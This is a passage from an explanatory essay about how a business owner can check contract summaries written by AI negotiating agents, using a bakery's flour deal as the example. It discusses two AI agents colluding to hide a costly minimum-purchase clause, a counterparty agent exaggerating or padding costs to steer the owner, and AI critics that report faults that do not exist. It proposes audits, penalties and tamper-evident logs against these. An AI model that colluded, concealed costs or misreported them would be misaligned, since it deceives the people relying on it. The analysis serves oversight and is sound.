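| Summariser with no future dealings | Some help | Helps | No help | No help |
| Reward for exposing an omission | Helps if large enough | Helps if large enough | Helps if large enough | Little help |
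| Random audit by a careful reader | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

If the owner collects both accounts before either agent sees the other's, neither agent can wait to see whether the other has kept quiet. This works best together with a reward. Suppose the owner pays $2,000 to an agent's operator for a serious cost that only its account mentions, and charges the other operator $2,000 for leaving it out. Mentioning the cost then earns the operator $2,000 if the other agent stays silent and avoids the charge if the other agent speaks, so it is better in either case, as long as the operator has nothing else to lose. Competition authorities rely on similar reasoning when they let the first cartel member to confess escape its fine.

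The mill also stands to lose its expected $6,000, and two companies that meet every week may still prefer to stay silent. Large rewards also encourage agents to report costs that hardly matter, a problem discussed in the next section.

Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions survive, and that this may be why organisations hire outside consultants and rely on civil servants who move between posts. The AI equivalent is a fresh copy of a model that writes one summary, with no memory of earlier deals and no information about which company built the other agent. The copy has no future dealings to protect, but the mill does, and if the mill writes the copy's instructions, it can tell the copy to be discreet.

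Using different providers mainly reduces the risk that both agents miss the same problem, though models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes, as a later section explains. It doesn't help when both sides just want to close the deal. It may also be sensible to hide each agent's identity from the other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2025 study in which language models forming networks tended to connect with models like themselves.

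Tirole also predicts that organisations exposed to collusion will come to be run by impersonal rules. The bakery's rule could be to put the fixed list of questions suggested earlier to both agents. The questions make the minimum harder to hide. They also help if both agents have overlooked it, because an agent will probably find the minimum when it works out the bill for a year with no orders.

A random audit works against all four routes, provided that the reader doesn't share the agents' interests or their blind spot. A company should choose some of its audits at random from the contracts on which the two accounts agree, because agents that collude produce matching accounts. Auditing only the contracts on which the accounts disagree would save money but miss this collusion. If 5% of the contracts with matching accounts hide a serious cost, a company that carefully reads 10 of them has a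 40% chance of finding at least one such cost, and a company that reads 30 has a 79% chance.

The argument above may overstate the danger, because collusion is hard to sustain among many different systems. Each agent has to recognise that the other is keeping quiet, expect to meet it again and have some way to punish it for speaking. In a market with hundreds of mills and dozens of software companies, any given pair may rarely meet, and *d* would be low. Collusion is also less likely when more agents have to keep quiet. If each agent independently had an 80% chance of keeping quiet about a cost, two agents would both do so 64% of the time, but five would all do so only 33% of the time.

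The flour deal has only two agents, however, so the owner must add readers, such as a rival mill or a paid reviewer, to get the benefit of numbers. The calculation also assumes that the agents decide independently, which they don't if they are all paid when the deal is signed or all run on the same model. A market with hundreds of mills can be concentrated if two or three software companies negotiate for most of them. A company that buys from many suppliers could check for this by recording who runs the AI on the other side of each deal and how often the same two providers are paired.

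## Exaggeration, trivial objections and conflicting claims

When the two AIs collude, the owner gets two accounts that agree too well. But the other side's summary can also contain so many objections that it is hard to tell which ones matter, or directly contradict the report from the owner's own agent.

*Exaggeration* means overstating a real cost. For example, the mill's agent might write that the minimum would cost the bakery $99,360 in a 60-tonne year. But that is the whole bill, and the bakery would have paid $72,000 at the old price anyway, so its actual loss is $27,360.

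*Padding* means adding costs that are true but trivial. The summary might list a $15 charge for replacing a lost delivery note, a rule that pallets must be returned within 60 days, and 20 similar items, with the minimum purchase seventeenth on the list. An owner who has time to check only five of the 23 items, chosen at random, has a 22% chance of checking the one that matters.

A *conflict* arises when the two agents make claims that can't both be true. Suppose the bakery's agent reports that the owner can leave the contract at three months' notice, and the mill's agent writes that it runs for the full year. The owner can settle that by reading the termination clause, and can check the message log if the agents disagree about whether the mill ever offered $1,150 a tonne. But no record can settle a disagreement about whether wheat will be cheaper next spring.

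### Why a seller would overstate the costs of its own deal

The mill wants the owner to sign, so we expect it to understate the costs. If it has come to regret the deal, it may instead exaggerate them to frighten the owner off.

Suppose wheat becomes more expensive after the two agents have agreed, and the mill regrets giving an 8% discount. An alarming summary could lead the bakery's owner to reopen the talks, and the mill could then offer to drop the minimum in return for a price of $1,150 a tonne. If the bakery has a 5% chance of needing only 60 tonnes in a year and otherwise needs 100, it would pay an average of $109,848 a year under the agreed contract and $112,700 under the new one. The extra $2,852 a year would buy protection that is worth its price only if the chance of a bad year is above about 13%.

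The mill may also want to make the bakery's agent look careless. If the owner replaces a tough negotiator with a softer one, the mill could make up for a lost sale over several renewals. If the owner pays a bounty for each omission, the mill gains by reporting one cost as five separate omissions.

Even an honest mill has a reason to pad the summary. Earlier sections suggested a penalty for costs the summary leaves out, perhaps $12,000 or more. The mill loses nothing by adding another line, so a cautious lawyer would tell it to list everything.

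### When lawyers earned fees for finding omissions

Lawsuits over American mergers have worked much like a bounty for finding omissions. When a listed company agrees to a takeover, its shareholders usually vote on the deal after receiving a long document called a proxy statement. Lawyers would sue on the shareholders' behalf, arguing that the proxy statement left out important facts. The company would then add some facts and pay the lawyers' fee. The shareholders would give up their right to sue over the deal and receive no money.

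Fisch, Griffith and Solomon (2015), in *Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation*, tested whether the extra facts changed any votes. They reasoned that companies publish good news without prompting, so anything a lawsuit forces out should be bad news and reduce support for the deal. They collected votes on 453 takeovers of listed US companies, announced from 2005 onwards and completed by the end of 2012.

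Shareholders approved nearly all of the takeovers, and in half of them at least 99.0% of the votes cast were in favour. Among 153 deals where the lawsuit produced only extra disclosures, the median vote in favour was 99.1%. After allowing for the price and other features of each deal, Fisch and colleagues found no significant effect of these disclosures on any of three measures of support.

Shareholder support did vary with the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that tells investors how to vote. Median support was 99.0% where ISS recommended the deal and 80.9% in the 15 cases where it didn't. ISS may have predicted what shareholders already thought, but the figures are consistent with busy readers relying more on one trusted adviser than on added pages of detail.

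The study can't rule out that a serious disclosure would matter, because it covers only completed takeovers and would miss any disclosure that stopped a deal. It does suggest that the typical disclosure was worth very little, though courts were awarding the lawyers several hundred thousand dollars for it.

In January 2016 Andre Bouchard, then the head of Delaware's main business court, refused to approve one of these settlements, in a lawsuit over the property website Zillow's purchase of its rival Trulia (Bouchard, 2016, *In re Trulia, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*). The original proxy ran to 224 pages, ten of which summarised the analysis by Trulia's bank. The lawyers wanted up to $375,000 for obtaining four kinds of further detail about that analysis. They called one addition important, an estimate that the merger would bring $175 million in savings and extra revenue. That figure was already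 in a table elsewhere in the original proxy, which the lawyers learned only when the judge told them at the hearing.

Bouchard concluded that none of the additions was even helpful and that this one may have confused people. As in the other class actions described earlier, both sides wanted the settlement approved, so he had to read the proxy closely himself to find the unhelpful additions.

Trivial disclosures can also hide a serious problem. Bouchard cites the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro, where another Delaware judge rejected a settlement for extra disclosures after finding the decision a "very close call." New lawyers took over, and shareholders eventually recovered more than $100 million on claims that the settlement would have ended. A bakery owner who has dealt with 22 small objections may likewise feel that someone has examined the contract thoroughly, and stop looking.

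Under the decision, lawyers could expect approval only if the new information corrected a "plainly material" omission, meaning one whose importance was not a close call, and if shareholders kept most of their other claims. At first this seemed to work. The share of takeovers above $100 million that attracted a lawsuit fell from 93% in 2014 to 64% in 2016, according to Financier Worldwide's *The narrowing window for the ‘merger tax’ in M&A stockholder lawsuits*. *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation* (2017) found more dismissals and smaller fees, but also that lawyers had begun to file in other states and in federal court.

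In federal court, the lawyers used a different method. The company would voluntarily disclose a few more facts, the lawyers would drop the case because it no longer had a purpose, and the company would pay them a "mootness fee". *Mootness Fees* (Thomas, Cain and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2014 only 4% of the deals that faced lawsuits had one in federal court, and no lawyer received such a fee. By 2018, 77% had a federal lawsuit, and lawyers collected a mootness fee in 63% of litigated cases. Delaware required disclosure and a judge's review before lawyers could end a case this way, while the federal rules required neither notice to shareholders nor court approval if the lawyers withdrew early enough (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Mootness Fees*, 2019).

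Plaintiffs were still filing these suits in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fees Pushing $100,000 Fuel Doomed M&A Lawsuits Lawyers Call Easy* (2024). That year a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the drug maker Akorn that judges must review whether such lawsuits were proper in the first place. Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that the court repeated its earlier remark that litigation which pays only the lawyers is "no better than a racket". Mayer Brown (2024) expects the ruling to help companies refuse to pay.

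An owner who offers a bounty should therefore pay only for a cost that is plainly important and that the agent's report doesn't already contain. The owner should also expect strict rules for the summary to push the padding elsewhere. For example, the mill's agent can put its other 22 objections in a covering letter.

The merger lawyers were outsiders who earned a fee for almost anything they found, so the lawsuits are better evidence about paid reviewers and bounties than about an unpaid summary from the mill.

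### How lay people cope with opposed experts

When accounts conflict and the owner can't follow the details, the owner has to decide whom to believe. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) recreated this situation in *Competition in the Courtroom*, using math problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Students chose between two answers, winning 50 cents if right and losing 50 cents if wrong. Before each problem, two other participants saw the correct answer, and each told the group which one to pick. One of these "experts" earned money when the group was right, and the other when it was wrong. Everyone knew this, but the students didn't know which expert was which.

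In some versions, the experts could also argue for their answers over three rounds, or paid a penalty for lying. The table shows estimated winnings per problem in cents, first by the students' own maths scores and then by problem difficulty.

| What the students heard | Lower scores | Higher scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
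| Opposed experts who gave reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Opposed experts, $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Opposed experts, $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

A later breakdown of the results shows that two bare, conflicting answers did not help the students with lower scores. *Nothing But the Truth?*, an earlier report on the same experiments, is more optimistic because it found that competition alone made the experts truthful enough to improve decisions overall.

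Reasons helped a lot on easy problems but not at all on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the hard problems' explanations were too difficult to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Penalties helped on both kinds of problem. A $1 penalty was nearly as effective as a $15 one, even though an expert could typically gain as much as $5.50 by misleading the whole group.

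In another version, the researchers secretly corrected false statements half the time, and students lost 9 cents on each hard problem. When the researchers also fined experts $1 for each lie they caught, students won 43 cents. Chance probably explains part of a difference that large, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number.

The flour minimum is an easy problem because the owner can follow the reason and check it. For a hard problem, such as a price formula based on a wheat index and an exchange rate, the experiment suggests that penalizing false statements will help much more than letting the agents argue.

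Disagreement can also make people distrust everyone involved. In its 1993 Daubert decision, the US Supreme Court assumed that cross-examination and opposing experts would protect juries from bad science. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of her career testing that assumption, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution had no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods.

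Jurors convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad. The second expert made them more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at telling sound research from flawed. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reached the same conclusion after three further studies. According to Kovera's review, jurors who heard two experts disagree began to doubt that scientists accepted the research at all.

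Professionals weren't much better. When Kovera and colleagues showed lawyers research that the other side wanted to present in court, 95% said they would try to exclude it, regardless of its quality. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. If a counterparty objects to everything, its objections are equally uninformative. Repeated exaggerated warnings could also lead an owner to stop trusting an accurate report from a loyal agent.

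A few methods did help jurors judge the evidence. They did better when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them each flaw and explain why it undermined the conclusion. Cross-examination sometimes helped too, for instance when it pointed out that a study had no control group. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors became more sensitive to the quality of evidence after a cross-examination that highlighted specific flaws, partly because it made their discussion more productive. An objection to the flour contract should likewise name the clause and show the sum.

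### What AI adds

AI critics sometimes report faults that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in computer code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some that could mislead people reading its comments. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but using a better model doesn't remove the incentive to object. As an earlier section described, critics that received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution rarely conceded that one was correct.

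Bounties make the problem worse. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of which were written with AI and described flaws that didn't exist. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each report, even though the sender could produce it in almost no time.

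The same imbalance applies to a contract. A person who has to type out objections will probably stop after ten. An AI model can write 40 within a minute, and the bakery's agent can answer with 40 replies. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the owner would need more than two and a half hours to check all 80. An owner without that much time may ask an AI model to summarize the exchange, but would then be relying on a single account again.

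The writing may also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If the mill's agent is trying to reopen the talks, its warning about the minimum may sound equally convincing whether the loss is $27,360 or $2,736. The owner should therefore look at the figures before reading prose about them.

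### Rules for a usable summary

The first rule is to tie each claim to a clause, an amount of money and the conditions under which the bakery would have to pay it. This makes exaggeration easy to catch. If the mill's agent writes that the minimum costs $99,360, the owner can ask what the bill would have been without the contract. The rule also exposes padding, because an entry such as "$15 per lost delivery note" looks trivial even to someone who has never bought flour in bulk. Costs that depend on forecasts are harder to check, because the mill can put a figure on a rise in the wheat price but the owner cannot verify how likely the rise is.

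The owner may also want probabilities. The mill can give them for events on its own side, for example by reporting that 3 of its last 50 deliveries were late. Only the owner can judge how likely a 60-tonne year is, but the mill can give the break-even chance, calculated earlier as about 26%. The owner then only has to decide whether the real chance is above or below that number.

A cap on the number of claims is the simplest defence against padding. With a limit of three, the owner can check every claim in a few minutes. But the mill could fill the three places with minor costs and say it had no room for the minimum. So the rule should require the three *largest* costs, ranked by what the bakery would lose in a bad year that the owner defines, such as one when it orders no flour. Leaving out a larger cost would then break the rule. A long contract may have more than three serious costs, so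 a company could raise the limit for its biggest deals.

Penalties for false claims should work better than penalties for silence, because an overstatement is written down where anyone can check it. Suppose the owner checks half of the claims, and the mill gains nothing from an exaggeration that the owner catches. If the mill could gain $2,852 a year by frightening the owner into a worse deal, a penalty slightly above $2,852 would deter it for a one-year contract. In the earlier example, an omission that the owner had the same 50% chance of discovering needed a penalty of $12,000. The experiment with maths problems also suggests that even a modest penalty could help.

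Such a penalty doesn't stop the mill's agent from padding its list with trivial costs, since claims about them are true. It might also lead the agent to use vague wording that nobody can prove false, so it needs the rule about clauses and amounts. The penalty should also apply to understatement, because otherwise the mill will report the lowest figure it can defend.

If the bakery's agent is allowed a single reply, it could catch mistakes that the owner would miss. In the Trulia case, Bouchard thought that an opponent would have pointed out that the $175 million figure was already in the proxy. The bakery's agent could likewise point out padding and correct a bill that the mill had overstated. But if the agent left out the minimum to begin with, it may use its reply to play the minimum down. The reply should be short and cite the contract or the log, and the owner should check the mill's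 claims before reading the reply. Allowing more rounds risks the kind of quarrel that seems to have made the experts' reasons useless on hard problems.

California has used a similar set of rules for decades. Before a vote on a proposed law, the state sends households a guide with an argument of up to 500 words for each side and a rebuttal of up to 250. Voters have 20 days to inspect the text before it goes to print, and a judge can order changes if there is clear proof that a statement is false or misleading. The arguments are still largely predictions and appeals to values, which voters can't look up and a judge has no power to remove.

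Oregon added another step in 2010. A panel of about two dozen randomly chosen voters questioned both campaigns for several days and wrote a page of findings for the state's voter pamphlet. In survey experiments, John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the panel's page answered factual questions about the proposed law more accurately. For the bakery, this is a reason to have someone check the disputed facts before the owner reads the arguments, though a panel would be far too expensive for one flour contract.

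Under these rules, the mill's agent could write the following:

1. Clause 7 makes you pay for at least 90 tonnes a year, or $99,360, even if you order no flour.
2. In a 60-tonne year, you would pay $27,360 more than at your old price. If you need 100 tonnes in all other years, the deal loses you money on average once the chance of a 60-tonne year is above 26%.
3. No other clause can cost you more than $1,000 in a year.

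The owner can check the first line against the contract and the second with a calculator. The mill is most likely to resist the third, because it turns silence about any other large cost into a false statement. But the third line also saves the mill from listing the pallets and delivery notes. If the contract contained a $5,000 fee for leaving early, the mill's agent would have to mention it, refuse to write the line, or risk the penalty. If it refused, the owner would know to read the rest of the contract before signing.

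## The counterparty's summary compared with a critic of one's own

The mill's summary needs caps, penalties and spot checks because the mill wants the deal signed. The bakery's owner could do without most of these safeguards by giving the contract to a second AI system and telling it to find everything wrong with the deal. This critic would work for the owner and lose nothing if the owner refused to sign.

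A critic of one's own would also be much cheaper than a lawyer. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes a small model for Japanese law that reviews a short contract in one to two minutes on a graphics processor that rents for $1.86 an hour, or about 3 to 6 cents per review. A leading model would cost more, though probably only a few dollars. The mill's summary could cost more than the critic if the mill adds the cost of any bond or legal risk to the price of flour.

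### What each of them knows and wants

| | The mill's agent | A hired critic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The purpose of each clause, the mill's plans and costs, the offers it made | The contract, the log and whatever the owner tells it |
| Incentive | Wants a signature | Doesn't need a signature, but may be too eager to find faults |
| Confidentiality | The owner can't safely tell it much | The owner can tell it nearly everything |
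| Cost | Cheap to write, but penalties and bonds add to the price | Cents or a few dollars |
| Independence | Has the mill's information, but may run on the same model as the bakery's agent | The owner can choose a different model, but it may still miss the same things |

The critic's clearest advantage is that the owner can tell it things in confidence that the mill could use in bargaining. If the owner tells it that the bakery may lose the supermarket that buys a third of its bread, the critic can calculate that the bakery would then need about 67 tonnes of flour a year and pay $18,960 more for them than at the old price.

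The critic's incentives aren't perfect either. Its training may have rewarded it for objecting, and a company that sells contract reviews may want its critic to find a problem every time, so that customers feel the review was worth paying for.

### What the contract and the log show by themselves

The owner may not need an adversary for some problems. A simpler remedy is to give the owner or the critic the full contract and a complete log of the talks. The mill has already seen both, so this reveals nothing new to it.

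The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning nobody can change it without leaving a trace. The software can, for example, attach a short code to each message, calculated from the message and the code before it. Editing an old message then changes its code and every code that follows. If both sides keep a copy of the latest code, either can show that the other has altered the log. The codes don't cover anything the agents say elsewhere, so the agents should have no other channel.

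A simple program can use such a log to list every offer either side made, which makes a misstated offer easy to catch. The list would also expose an agent that claims to have made an offer it didn't, or that hides an offer it received, such as the mill's $1,150 a tonne with no minimum.

The log omits anything nobody wrote down, such as the lowest price the mill would have accepted. The contract may also contain a clause whose effect only the drafter foresees. Suppose clause 11 charges the bakery for freight from whichever depot the mill uses. Freight from the nearest depot costs $5 a tonne, but the mill plans to close it and deliver from another at $25. A bakery that buys 100 tonnes a year would then pay an extra $2,000 annually. A good critic might notice that clause 11 lets the mill choose the depot, but without knowing about the planned closure, it would have no reason to treat this as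 a main concern.

### How well AI finds unfavourable terms

Shin, who developed the Japanese legal model, also tested how well AI systems spot the risks in a clause. Each system had to advise a start-up on one clause at a time from model contracts published by the Japanese government. The official commentary supplied three to six points to raise about each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 raised 48% of them, and the smaller open models raised between 17% and 27%. Opus also graded the answers, which may have inflated its score. Another reviewer could still add many of the points Opus missed, though missing half of the points doesn't mean it missed half of the bad clauses.

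One clause required a company to get consent before using a licensed trademark on similar goods. The commentary explains that under Japanese law, anyone can demand that a trademark be cancelled if the licensee misuses it. Opus identified this risk, while Shin's model listed missing royalties and an unclear term, objections that apply to almost any licence. Whoever drafted the clause would know its purpose without having to infer it.

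A critic can also raise too many objections. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and other flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. In one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered contracts, but its overall accuracy was only about 48% because it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones. That model is now old, and newer ones should do better.

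*RedlineBench*, which tests AI models on negotiating software contracts over several rounds, found the opposite fault. The models accepted too many of the other side's changes. They were also weak at judging what matters commercially to the seller, but the mill's agent can learn that from the mill.

### Whether the critic misses the same things

A critic adds little if it misses the same things as the bakery's agent. That risk is greatest when both run on the same model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking works better between model families than within one.

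A fresh copy of the same model can still catch some mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons, including that a checker has a narrower task and can look up the evidence for one claim. A copy that is given the contract and only has to work out the bill for a bad year may well notice a minimum that the negotiating copy lost track of.

Choosing a critic from another developer helps less than you might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together.

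Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The three judges therefore supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, though this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of their majority vote. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/*ρ*. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

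Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so they mostly added different mistakes, and many more of them.

Other studies find that models share errors to varying degrees. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The figures depend on the grading. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation between models from six labs fell from 0.43 to 0.21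 when the same answers were scored differently.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide the evidence closest to the flour deal. They hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models from different developers to work out what the parties had agreed. Choosing among four answers, the models were right 87% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.54. All six failed on the same five contracts. In each, the hidden clause reversed a usual rule, for example by letting a company sublicense its rights to anyone without asking. Across all the contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual rule and 59.8% when it didn't.

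In a separate test, Arbel and Hoffman used a contract between a bottle maker and a tea company. The hidden clause let the bottle maker charge for unused bottles it had made based on the tea company's forecast. In 84 runs, a model correctly concluded that the tea company had to pay, but it never gave the right basis for the price. In 81 of those runs, it gave the price listed at the start of the contract instead.

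A critic that can read the clause has an easier job than these models did. But the models shared a tendency to lean towards what contracts usually say, so if a contract is unclear about something unusual, the bakery's agent and a critic from another company may both assume the usual rule.

The mill's agent probably runs on a similar model and would make many of the same assumptions. But the mill can tell its agent why the clause is there, and this matters more than which company built the model.

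### A hundred deals

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company signs 100 deals, 20 of which hide a serious cost. The counterparty's summary flags 40% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. The company's hired critic flags 70% and 15%, respectively.

| Who checks | Bad deals flagged | Bad deals missed | Good deals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty only | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Critic only | 14 | 6 | 12 |
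| Both, with independent errors | 16.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| Both, but the counterparty flags only bad deals the critic also catches | 14 | 6 | 12 to 20 |

If the summary and the critic make independent errors, both miss a bad deal 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time, which leaves 3.6 of the 20 bad deals unflagged. Both correctly pass a good deal 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, so together they wrongly flag about 19 good deals.

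The company could instead add a second critic as good as the first. If the two critics' errors were independent, only 1.8 bad deals would get past both. But with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models, 4.2 would. A counterparty that flags only 40% of bad deals could help slightly more than a second critic that flags 70%, as long as its errors are independent of the first critic's.

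The counterparty's summary might not add anything. With these miss rates, it adds nothing once the correlation reaches 0.53, and Arbel and Hoffman found almost exactly that level between models reading contracts.

Hiring a critic also makes the mill more candid, but mainly about costs that the critic would probably have found anyway. If the mill knows that the owner has a critic with a 70% chance of finding the minimum, any penalty above $8,571 outweighs the $6,000 that the mill expects to lose by mentioning it. But the critic doesn't raise the chance of discovering the mill's plans for its depot, so the mill has no added reason to disclose them.

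How much the extra false alarms matter depends on what the owner does with them. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test of AI contract checking that scores models mainly on how many errors they find, because missing a real problem costs much more than dismissing a false flag. If the counterparty's errors are independent of the critic's, using both catches 2.4 more bad deals than the critic alone and raises 6.8 more false alarms. Suppose each bad deal costs $1,488, as the flour contract does when the chance of a bad year is 30%, and the owner spends $50 of time on each false alarm. The extra catches then save $3,571, and the extra alarms cost $340.

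The result changes if false alarms lead the owner to refuse good deals. When the chance of a bad year was 10%, the flour contract was worth $5,904 a year to the bakery. If the owner refused one in ten of the good deals that set off the extra alarms, the loss would be about $4,015, more than the second account had saved.

### What to put in front of the owner

Research suggests that the critic should show the owner where to look without giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judged the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences that the fact-checker was least sure about, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw only its search results and quotations from sources.

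Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right, but they trusted it too much when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't measurably improve. Showing them two AI explanations for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt. Giving the owner two opposing summaries may therefore not help either, although these people were checking general facts, not a contract they had to sign.

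Once people had more experience of the task, even the quotations stopped helping, and the full version with verdicts made them less accurate. A purchasing department that reviews contracts every day may therefore gain less than a bakery owner who signs one flour contract a year.

Checking a wrong answer can also leave people more convinced of it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people questions on contract law and other specialist subjects, along with answers from GPT-4, now a very old model, that were right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, people were right 74% of the time, so accepting every answer would have worked just as well. Those who also had research tips written by the same model were right 73% of the time. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, people's confidence in it still rose during their research. An owner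 who starts with a cheerful report from the bakery's agent could likewise grow more confident in it while checking it, even if it's wrong. It might help to look up the bill for a bad year before reading the report, though the study didn't test that.

AI help worked much better when the hard part was finding the right passage. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for US courts, which have to check the paperwork before ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. The assistant cites the documents it relies on. People who used it reviewed the average requirement 25.9% faster and made up to 62% fewer errors on requirements that took a lot of searching. Finding the minimum in a long supply contract is a similar task. The critic could show the owner the text of clause 7, any messages in the log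 that mention it and the bill for a bad year, then let the owner decide.

### Deals in which the counterparty has something to add

For a standard contract with a fixed price and no unusual clauses, a critic with the contract and the log can find nearly everything the mill's summary could include, so the summary would mostly add more to read.

The mill can add more than the critic when the cost depends on the mill's own future choices. The critic can see that clause 11 lets the mill change depots, but only the mill knows whether it intends to. The same goes for a software supplier that may withdraw a feature, or a landlord who may start building work next door. The critic could still help by writing questions for the mill, such as which depot it expects to use next year and what freight from there would cost. Since the owner can't check the answers, it's safer to ask for a contract term that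 makes the mill pay any extra freight if it changes depots.

The counterparty may also have seen how the same terms worked out for other customers. If 11 of the 40 bakeries with a minimum paid last year for flour they didn't take, the owner would learn more about the clause from that figure than from any reading of it. The mill can report the figure without naming its customers.

The counterparty's summary may also be more useful than your own critic on clauses the counterparty wrote specially for the deal. The models that Arbel and Hoffman tested were least reliable when a clause departed from the usual rule, while the counterparty knows what it wanted the departure to achieve.

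Finally, the mill can give assurances that a critic can't. The mill may be liable if it writes that no other clause can cost more than $1,000 a year and that's false, while the same statement from the critic is only an opinion. So the mill's statement can be worth having even when the critic has already found every cost in the contract.
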